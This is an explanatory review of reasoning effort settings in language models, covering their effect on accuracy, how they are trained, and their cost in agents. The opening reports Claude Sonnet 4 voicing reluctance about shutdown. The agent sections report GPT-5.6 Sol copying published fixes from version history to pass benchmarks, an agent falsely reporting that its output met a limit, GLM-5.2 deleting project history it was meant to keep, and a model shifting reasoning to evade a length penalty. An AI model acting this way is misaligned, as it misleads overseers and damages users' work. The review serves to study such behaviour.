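Without thinking, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often expressed reluctance about being shut down, while questioning whether the preference was real or simulated. These multiple-choice answers don't show that the model would resist a shutdown. The researchers focused on this question set because it had a clear trend, while most of the others were flat or noisy.

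### Results on current models

On some tasks, thinking longer makes recent models much more accurate. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles about what is in front of or behind what. Raising the effort setting from none to low increased accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. At medium and high effort, the model stayed nearly perfect up to size 1,024 on the test's scale. At low effort, it was already giving inconsistent answers to equivalent puzzles at that size. At size 2,048, the model was inconsistent even at high effort, solving 94% of the original puzzles but only 65% of the equivalent ones.

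More thinking helps less when a model misreads its evidence. On the 85 visual questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no thinking to its "xhigh" setting multiplied the cost per question by nearly 100. Its correct answers rose from two (2.4%) to nine (10.6%). Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its accuracy.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CaveBench* that higher effort can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. In their test, a model sees seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with swinging pendulums. It must work out which outside controls someone operated at each of six steps, and it scores only if all six answers are right. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

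The effect also varied by apparatus. Sol's score rose from four out of ten to ten on the one involving pendulums, but fell from seven to five on one involving light patterns in a stressed material. Lin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that more thinking leads a model to use more details from the images, which it may misread. Gemini scored 21.5% on the same questions in their main comparison, higher than at either effort level here, so other settings or chance may matter as much as effort.

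A higher total score can also hide losses on individual questions. In one comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the model solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort, but failed some it had solved at low effort. Some of these losses are due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a question at either setting, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. The losses were larger when models worked as agents.

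### Why long traces are more often wrong

Longer reasoning traces are associated with more errors partly because harder problems lead to both. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), wrong answers from Qwen3-8B tended to have longer traces than right ones, and traces also got longer as problems got harder. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly using 500 tokens each, and 40% of hard ones using 5,000. Long traces would then look harmful, even if cutting them short would reduce its accuracy on hard questions from 40% to 20%.

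Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem, but an attempt that starts badly often runs long because the model has to backtrack. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this happened in their tests. Wang and colleagues report that choosing the shortest of 16 responses raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from an average of 73.8% to 83.2%. This is a useful way to pick an answer, but stopping the longer attempts early might not have made them right. The same doubt applies to the right-hand column of the table above.

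*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan but differed in length. For one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 in ordinary samples and about zero once the plan was fixed. When longer traces did help, the useful extra text was often a check of the work. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on questions a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the trace was close to the average length of its correct answers, or slightly shorter.

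The best evidence that extra thinking itself can lower accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers vary how long a model thinks about the same questions. Muennighoff and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues did this by adding the word "Wait", Gema and colleagues by requesting budgets, and Lin and colleagues by changing effort settings. *Free Energy Heuristics* used instructions. Because the questions stay the same, their difficulty can't explain a fall in accuracy. But these methods may change more than the length of thinking. For example, adding "Wait" implies that the last answer was wrong, and requesting a budget may encourage a model to use all of it.

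One way that extra thinking could do harm is by giving a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each time it reconsiders, it changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability *a*, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability *b*. Its accuracy then goes from *p* to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Reconsidering raises accuracy only if *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 5% and *b* is 20%, that threshold is 80%. A model that starts at 40% rises to 50%, while one that starts at 95% falls to about 91%. This would explain why accuracy falls most on easy questions. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, *a* was about 38%, partly because they had trained the model only on examples where the earlier answers were wrong. If the rates are fixed, accuracy moves steadily towards the threshold. For accuracy to rise and then fall, as in Ghosal and colleagues' results, the rates would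 have to worsen as the trace grew, or differ between questions.

Training may also have taught models to write too much. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe rewards a correct answer regardless of length, so rechecking isn't penalised and sometimes leads to a reward. Muennighoff and colleagues even favoured long traces when they chose their training examples. The savings Chen and colleagues achieved fit this explanation but don't show that the original training rewarded length directly.

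There is better evidence that training affects whether longer thinking helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy and did not clearly help a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning only 35 to 40 tokens long.

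## How models are trained to follow an effort setting

A model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at every effort setting, and only its prompt changes. The setting is usually a few words or a number in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. Developers train the model to think briefly at some settings and at length at others, and several have published their methods.

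### Keywords in the system prompt

OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have three reasoning levels. A line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", selects the level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), raising the level makes the average reasoning trace longer. On AIME 2025, without tools, the larger model's accuracy rose from 50.4% at low to 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The card doesn't specify which reward produced this behaviour.

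He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkDial*, published a full recipe for the same kind of control, starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They first made examples of the same problems solved at three lengths. High mode used complete reasoning traces. For medium and low modes, they cut the traces to about half and a quarter of their length, added a closing phrase and generated a new answer from what was left. They kept only examples whose answers were still correct. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to associate each mode's system prompt with a particular reasoning length.

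The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers first trained high mode for accuracy alone for 95 steps. For another 40 steps, they added a length reward, multiplied by 0 in high mode, 0.5 in medium and 1 in low. Before multiplication, this reward ranged from +0.5 for the shortest response in a group to −0.5 for the longest, but wrong answers couldn't earn a positive length reward, however short they were.

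Medium mode halved the thinking tokens and lost less than 10% of performance, while low mode cut them by three quarters and lost less than 15%. Without the fine-tuning on three lengths, the modes interfered with each other and high mode became much less accurate.

During reinforcement learning, the model also began to put its reasoning in the answer instead of the trace. The traces got shorter, but the total number of tokens went up. According to He and colleagues, this happened because they had cut the traces in their low-mode examples so severely that reasoning spilled into the answers. They fixed it by subtracting 0.5 from the reward when an answer contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" and adding 0.5 when it didn't.

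### Stopping the trace at a budget

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can think or answer directly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers took a model that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned it on a mixture of responses with and without thinking. A /think or /no_think flag in the prompt indicated which kind to write. Some of the thinking examples had no flag, so that the model would think by default. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that only the two flagship models went through this stage. The smaller ones learned both modes from the flagships.

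Users can also set a token budget for the thinking. When the thinking reaches the limit, software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model has to answer now. The developers never trained Qwen3 to answer from unfinished reasoning, but they report that it could do so once it had learned both modes.

This is close to how Muennighoff and colleagues cut traces short in the experiments above, and it has the same weakness. The limit takes effect only when the trace reaches it, so the model can't plan for it and may have to stop in the middle of a calculation. But some models need a limit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tested thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 with four billion parameters. On a noticeable share of prompts, these models kept reasoning and never answered. Without a limit they scored close to zero, so the Mellum2 developers stopped every trace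 at 32,000 tokens.

### Merging specialists into one model

DeepSeek's V4 models have three modes: no thinking, high and max. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty and context window for each mode. Max mode also adds an instruction to the system prompt to test the logic against every edge case and write out each rejected hypothesis. Some of the difference between the modes may therefore come from this instruction.

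DeepSeek then used more than ten specialists, which also covered different subjects, to train a single model. The method is called on-policy distillation. The new model, or student, writes a response, and at each token training compares its probabilities for the next token with a specialist's. Training reduces the total difference

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *D*(*π* ‖ *π*ᵢ)

where *π* gives the student's probabilities, *π*ᵢ those of specialist *i*, and *w*ᵢ the weight of that specialist. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they match. Since the student writes the text itself, the specialists correct it in situations that it actually gets into. The prompt and response format differ between modes, so the student can learn to imitate a brief specialist in one mode and a long-winded one in another.

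### A penalty that depends on the setting

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, the company used a number from 1 to 100 instead of three separate modes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the complete formula. The system prompt states the effort value *b*, and the model writes several responses to each training question at each of several values. Training then subtracts from each response's reward

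min{ *C*, *k*(*b*) × *ℓ*/*L* }, with *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp(−(*b* − *b*₀)/*τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the number of thinking tokens, *L* is a reference length, and *C* is the largest possible deduction. *b*₀ is the lowest effort value used in training, *k*₀ is the penalty rate at that value, and *τ* controls how quickly the rate falls as effort rises.

DeepSeek doesn't disclose the constants, so this example uses made-up values: *k*₀ = 0.5, *b*₀ = 50, *τ* = 25, *L* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.6. The penalty rate is 0.5 at effort 50 and about 0.068 at effort 100. Before the penalty, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

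| Response | Thinking tokens | Reward at effort 50 | Reward at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Long, correct | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Short, wrong | 2,000 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Training compares each reward with the average for responses to the same question at the same effort value. If these three responses were the whole group, the average would be 0.43 at effort 50 and 0.64 at effort 100. The long correct response would score only 0.07 above average at effort 50 but 0.30 above average at effort 100, so training would encourage it much more strongly at the higher setting.

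The short correct response scores best at both settings. Thinking for 8,000 more tokens pays off only if it makes a right answer sufficiently more likely, by at least 40 percentage points at effort 50 or about five at effort 100. More generally, if *p*(*ℓ*) is the chance of solving a problem with *ℓ* tokens, the reward favours thinking up to the point where

*p*′(*ℓ*) = *k*(*b*)/*L*

This is the rule for sharing a budget among problems, with *k*(*b*)/*L* in place of *λ*. A higher effort setting lowers the penalty on each token.

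DeepSeek chose an exponential penalty because it makes the effect of the setting easy to predict. If the benefit of one more token also shrinks exponentially, as *a* exp(−*ℓ*/*s*), the best length is

*ℓ*\* = *s* ln(*aL*/*k*₀) + (*s*/*τ*)(*b* − *b*₀)

so each additional point of effort adds *s*/*τ* tokens. With *τ* = 25, going from effort 75 to 100 adds 2,000 tokens to a problem where *s* is 2,000, and 10,000 tokens to one where *s* is 10,000. Problems that keep benefiting from thought get more of it. DeepSeek calls this an approximation and doesn't claim that real lengths follow it exactly.

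Without the cap *C* on the deduction, a long correct answer could score below a short wrong one, and the model might learn to give up on hard problems. With *C* at 0.6, a correct answer always scores at least 0.4. But at effort 50 the deduction stops growing at 12,000 tokens, so thinking past that point doesn't lower the score any further.

In DeepSeek's tests, the setting also worked at values between those used in training. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the benefit was on hard questions. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the model already did well. The setting had a less regular effect with agents.

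Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, another model with downloadable weights, in July 2026. Its effort setting is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, which software writes into a system message. Reinforcement learning ties this number to a penalty for each token, much as in DeepSeek's method. The company's documentation page *Thinking effort* warns that an effort of 0 discourages reasoning but doesn't forbid it. Output length has a separate limit, which users may have to raise at high effort so that the answer isn't cut off.

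Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, also released in July, with a penalty for exceeding a limit set for each problem, rather than a penalty on every token. The limit includes tool-call arguments, the text that an agent passes to its tools. If these didn't count, an agent could keep its trace short by reasoning in the comments of a script, much as the ThinkDial model reasoned in its answers.

Other words in the prompt can make a model think longer. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), asking Kimi K3 to consider several approaches, or to think deeply, increased its thinking on six coding tasks about 15-fold, from a low median of 55 tokens. All 72 runs succeeded, including those with the plain prompt, so the extra thinking didn't solve any more tasks.

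### Absolute and relative targets

A user might prefer simply to say how many tokens the model should use. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to do this by adding a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question. They picked the target at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and gave the reward

*r* = *correct* − 0.0003 × |*target* − *length*|

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On mathematics questions, the average length came within about 3% of the target. On questions from other fields, it was off by 20% to 40%.

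A good target depends on how hard the question is. Suppose the target is 3,600 tokens and the model solves an easy question in 600. It loses 0.9 for being 3,000 tokens short, which leaves a reward of 0.1. It would have earned 1 by padding the trace to 3,600 tokens. Now suppose the target is 600 tokens and a hard question needs 3,600. A full attempt again loses 0.9, so it has to succeed more than 90% of the time to earn more on average than a wrong answer of 600 tokens, which earns 0. To set a sensible target, the user would have to know how hard the question is before anyone has worked on it.

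Aggarwal and Welleck's second version treats the number as a maximum. It multiplies *correct* by

0.5 + 0.0003 × (*target* − *length*)

limited to between 0 and 1. With a target of 3,600, the easy question solved in 600 tokens now earns the full 1, while a correct answer that uses all 3,600 earns 0.5. This removes the reason to pad, and the model often needed only half as many tokens as the first version. A generous maximum does little harm on easy questions, but a tight one still leaves too little for hard ones. Both rewards have also reached a commercial developer's model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with the exact version for about 300 steps and then the maximum version for about 100, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

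*e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets the token limit relative to the question. The prompt ends with a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort." During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, and *T* is 2.5 times the average length of the correct attempts. At effort *r*, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 if it uses fewer than *rT* tokens and 0 otherwise. When no attempt is correct, there is no limit.

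At 50% effort, the token limit is 500 for an easy question whose correct attempts average 400 tokens, and 10,000 for a hard question whose correct attempts average 8,000. The user can ask for the same effort on both without knowing which is harder. During training, repeated attempts at each question provide a measure of its difficulty, but on a new question the model has to judge difficulty from the text and its progress so far. It seems to do this fairly well. At full effort, a small model trained this way used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

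Kleinman and colleagues also tested a fixed penalty per token, divided by the number of points, from one to five, that the prompt offered for a correct answer. With a base penalty of 0.0001 per token, changing the points didn't change how long the model thought. At 0.001 it did, but traces stayed below 2,000 tokens on every set of questions and accuracy dropped sharply. The relative limit removes the need to find a penalty between these two values. It also tightens during training, because the average falls as the model learns shorter solutions. On mathematics, the final models used about a third as many tokens as the originals and were at least as accurate. On GPQA and MMLU, two tests of knowledge in other subjects, accuracy fell.

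### Adaptive thinking in Claude

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the experiments on longer thinking above, accepted a thinking budget in tokens. Newer Claude models decide how much to think, an approach called adaptive thinking, and the effort setting guides them without fixing a number of tokens. *the thinking lever talk*, a personal wiki's notes on a presentation, describes adaptive thinking as the default after Claude Opus 4.6.

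Like *e1*, this spares the user from estimating how hard each request is. But it makes the cost of a request harder to predict, and the amount of thinking harder to control in an experiment. For example, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared models as graders of proofs. The researchers could run Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning levels, but Claude Opus 4.7 didn't accept a manual budget, so the model itself determined how much thinking went into its result.

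### Settings offered in 2026

Most providers now offer named effort levels. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, Raschka counted roughly five or six levels for each of the three model sizes. One of them, Ultra, uses about the same effort as Max but finishes sooner by dividing the work among four subagents. Kimi K3 launched with max effort as its default, and Kimi promised low and high modes in later updates. The API now offers all three, according to Analytics Vidhya's *7 Kimi K3 Features That Make Every Other Model Feel Outdated*.

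| Model | Effort settings | Default or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Roughly five or six levels per model size | Ultra adds four subagents |
| Claude | Levels from low to max | The model decides how much to think; users can't turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Low (50), high (75), max (100) | The API has only these three presets |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high, max | Max by default; thinking is always on |
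| Inkling | None (0), minimal (0.01), low (0.3), medium (0.6), high (0.9), xhigh (0.99), or any number in the range | High by default |

The same effort label can mean different things to different providers, so comparing two providers' models at "high" doesn't compare them at the same amount of thinking. "High" is the middle of DeepSeek's three presets, but close to the top of Inkling's range. DeepSeek's "low" is halfway up its scale, and the company tested the model at half that value. The steps between levels can also be very uneven. In a demonstration with Claude Opus 4.7 described in *the thinking lever talk*, high effort used twice as many tokens as low, and max effort used ten times as many as low.

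### Why a higher setting isn't always better

These rewards don't require a model to do better at a higher setting. DeepSeek's formula compares a response only with others at the same effort value, so training never compares results at effort 100 with results at effort 50 on the same question. Raising the setting reduces the penalty for long traces, and the model learns to write them where they helped during training. On other kinds of tasks, it may write long traces that don't help. He and colleagues, Aggarwal and Welleck, and Kleinman and colleagues all used mathematics problems for their reinforcement learning.

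Some published scores fall at the highest effort setting. On Tau-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, gpt-oss-20b scored 32.0% at low effort, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high. On a set of difficult health conversations, it scored 9.0%, 12.9% and 10.8%. The larger gpt-oss-120b improved at every step on both tests. Chance may explain some of the smaller model's decline, since the drops are only a few points.

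A higher setting can also cost more without improving accuracy. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs, the high setting raised its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. It agreed with the reference grades on which proofs should pass 84% of the time at both settings, because the ten decisions that changed cancelled out. On a separate sample, gpt-oss-120b improved from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. Because the effect depends so much on the model and the task, Thinking Machines Lab advises users to try several effort values on their own task and compare several responses at each before choosing a value.

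## What a higher effort setting changes in an agent's work

A user usually chooses one effort setting for a whole task, and the harness sends it with every call. The setting can change how long the agent thinks before each action, which actions it takes and when it stops. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues compared settings while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. They tested eight models on single questions from AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond and on two sets of agent tasks. The first was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The second was 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent fixes problems in real software projects.

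Effort has been described as a credence good, the economists' term for something, such as car repairs, whose buyers can't tell even afterwards how much of it they needed. When a high-effort run succeeds, the user doesn't know whether low effort would have been enough, and repeating the task to find out is rarely worth the money.

The cost of a higher effort setting is easier to predict than its benefit. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, for a total of 2,700 runs with different task descriptions and effort settings. After one 11-cent run on a new task, a simple formula could predict what the task would cost with other descriptions and settings, with a typical error of 36%.

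### Tasks gained and lost

The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved. The highest setting was xhigh for the first four models and max for the others.

| Model | Thinking off | Low | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
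| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

Six of the eight models solved more tasks at their highest effort setting than at the lowest setting that had thinking turned on. GLM-5.2 solved the same number at both, and Kimi K3 solved fewer at its highest. Inkling did best without thinking, and Claude Sonnet 5 did as well without thinking as at xhigh effort.

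As with single questions, these totals don't show losses on individual tasks. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Every model lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between its lowest and highest settings.

Some of these losses are due to chance, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If Sol's 13 changed results had each been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Time and cost limits may also have caused some of them, since longer runs are more likely to reach these limits. Terminal-Bench stops an agent that runs out of time, and on SWE-Bench Pro a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its fix worked.

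Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer coding tasks whose creators had published four runs per task at each setting. This time, a task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve going from high to xhigh, and all five models tested lost at least one task at every step up. But the researchers say chance would produce about as many losses. So a model can fail at a higher setting on a task it solved at a lower one, but these results don't show that the higher setting made any particular task harder.

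### Paying more for the same result

Higher effort can raise costs even when an agent doesn't need it. Tasks that a model solved at every setting cost, on average, up to 42 times as much at higher effort as at the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. Because the model re-reads the history on each call, input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which accounts for almost half of the increase.

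The bill leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost as

*C* = *C*ₐₚᵢ + *wN*/(3600*r*)

where *C*ₐₚᵢ is the bill, *N* the number of tokens the model writes, *r* the number it writes per second, and *w* the user's hourly wage. With *w* set to the US average of $33.54, the $1.24 becomes $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes, so it overstates the cost for people who work on something else in the meantime.

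Running an agent with thinking turned off can cost more than running it at low effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without thinking and 5.4 at low effort. The extra calls led to more re-reading, which cost more than was saved on thinking tokens, so the tasks cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found something similar with Kimi K3. With reasoning off, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its messages and tool calls as at low effort, both on retail customer-service tasks and on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It used more of this visible output to interpret tool results, which it otherwise did largely in its reasoning trace. Across all the tasks in the study, the model used fewer tokens at low effort than with reasoning off and solved slightly more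 tasks.

### Longer thoughts or more steps

Once reasoning is on, a higher effort setting can make an agent think longer at each step or take more steps. On the customer-service tasks, Kimi K3 took about the same number of turns at every setting but wrote more per turn at higher settings. On SWE-bench Verified, it also took more turns. One likely reason is that a customer-service agent has only a few records to look up, whereas a coding agent can nearly always open another file or run another test. The share of reasoning devoted to checking grew most on the coding tasks, while the share devoted to finding information grew most in customer service.

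Raising the effort setting from low to high increased Kimi K3's success rate across the benchmarks from 69.7% to 78.4%, but only 27% of the extra tokens went to tasks that changed from failure to success. Most went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Going from high to max brought no measurable improvement, and only 12% of the extra tokens went to newly solved tasks. On tasks that Kimi K3 solved at both settings, max cost 1.62 times as much as high.

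Zeng and colleagues also had a second model mark unnecessary text, such as repeated information, padding, duplicate lookups and detours. It rated 66% of the agent's reasoning at max effort as useful. An agent can therefore do a lot of sensible work without changing the outcome.

To test these judgments, the researchers deleted repetition and padding from the reasoning as the agent worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41% of the reasoning and success barely changed, going from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use, it removed 46% and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas. The agent therefore needed some of its reasoning, but did almost as well with less than 60% of it.

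### More checking

Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in agents' trajectories to see what changed at higher effort. The biggest change was that agents checked their work more. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did so, both on tasks they solved at the lowest and highest settings and on tasks they failed at both settings. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both settings, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

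A check helps only if it tests the right thing. In a Terminal-Bench task about DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's grader found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 at max effort did more checking than at lower effort, but also deleted part of a project's history that it was supposed to keep.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that agents often overestimated the quality of the models they had built. On one measure, this happened in 83% of Claude Code's runs and about half of Codex's, with no sign of improvement at higher effort.

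*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that used tools to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because an agent with a nearly finished solution also has more to check.

Repeating a check that has already passed is harder to justify. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, the runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and succeeded no more often. Telling agents to be absolutely certain led them to make about two more tool calls after the tests had passed.

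### Finding the published answer

Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to look for an existing solution. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects, and the copies it gave to agents still contained the developers' fixes in the version history. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one xhigh run, Sol wrote its own fix, then found the developers' fix and replaced its work with a copy. That run cost $1.00, while the same model without thinking solved the task from the description and the code for $0.19.

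The researchers then removed the version history and restricted internet access. At xhigh, Sol's success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. At low effort, it fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%, so xhigh no longer had any advantage. Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low effort, but the restrictions blocked it.

After this change, all eight models scored 11 to 30 percentage points lower at their highest settings. Five of them still solved more tasks at that setting than at their lowest one with thinking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. Higher effort helped some models solve problems themselves, but the original test overstated the benefit. A developer might be glad if an agent reused a published fix, but copying one is little evidence of whether the agent could have written it.

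### Reasoning instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that relied on their own reasoning when they should have tried something and looked at the result. The paper calls this overthinking, although the word more often means any extra thinking that doesn't improve the outcome. Some agents kept planning without acting. Others issued a series of dependent actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and others gave up because they had predicted failure.

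The researchers used a model to score this behaviour from 0 to 10 in nearly 4,000 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified. Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. Differences in ability may partly explain this, since a weaker model may both misjudge its surroundings and write worse code.

Cuadron and colleagues found that a higher effort setting didn't make OpenAI's o1 overthink more. Its average overthinking score was 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort. It solved 29.1% of tasks at high effort, for a total of $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. When they ran o1 twice on each task at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% of tasks for $800.

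Changing how o1 used its tools helped far more than raising its effort. When the researchers let it call tools through its built-in format instead of writing commands as text, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its score fell to 1.05. They doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain, because it made much less difference on another test.

The wording of a prompt can also add reasoning without adding useful action. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, the request for several approaches that lengthened Kimi K3's thinking also multiplied the thinking tokens of six other models by 2.4 to 7.4. The agents typically worked out three extra approaches and discarded them, mostly without trying them in the code. They succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% with a plain prompt. But the tasks were small and the agents nearly always solved them, so comparing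 approaches could not have raised the success rate much. It might help more on tasks that involve choosing a design for a large program.

### Why the results differ between tasks

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, tested effort settings on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and verifying facts. The table combines results from its *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* and a follow-up, *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*.

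| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 to $0.46 |

FutureSearch argues that web research depends more on finding information than on reasoning about it. It says that at higher effort, models treat good findings as doubtful and follow up sources of little value. That is plausible, but differences of one or two points on this many tasks could be due to chance. The clearest change is the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

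The Claude 4.6 models may have gained because their effort setting also affects how many tool calls they make and how carefully they compare sources. FutureSearch noticed this when Opus 4.6 seemed to ignore instructions about how to research at low effort, a problem that medium effort fixed. Making an agent search more can help with tasks that depend on searching, even if longer thinking alone doesn't.

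The effect of raising effort also depends on the starting level. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Three of their four model pairs compared a Claude model without thinking to the same model with 4,096 thinking tokens, so the results are weak evidence about going from high to max effort on a current model.

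*OccuBench* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the tools and records of professional jobs. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to xhigh increased its success rate from 54.7% to 82.2%, while raising Claude Opus 4.6's from low to max increased its rate only from 70.2% to 73.8%.

Higher effort helps little on tasks that a model already solves. In Smékal's experiment, Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, while its typical cost per run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at max. The wording of the task affected cost more at low effort, where the most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest, compared with 1.61 times at max. Smékal suggests that a model at low effort has to reason to fill in details missing from the description, while at max it reasons at length anyway.

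The harness also affects how much a user can save by lowering the effort. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* tested the same effort-lowering controller in two harnesses, using Claude Sonnet 5 on five tasks. The controller cut costs by about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, which requested heavy reasoning by default, but only 19% in Claude Code. All the runs in DeepSeek's harness succeeded with or without the controller, so the default was wasteful on these tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether harder tasks would need the heavy reasoning.

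### Choosing a setting for each task

Since no setting was best for every task, Sun and colleagues tested ways to choose a setting for each task. In self-routing, a model reads the task description and picks the lowest setting at which it expects to succeed. This did not consistently do better than choosing settings at random. A description may not mention the obstacles that make a task hard, such as a missing file or a misleading error message.

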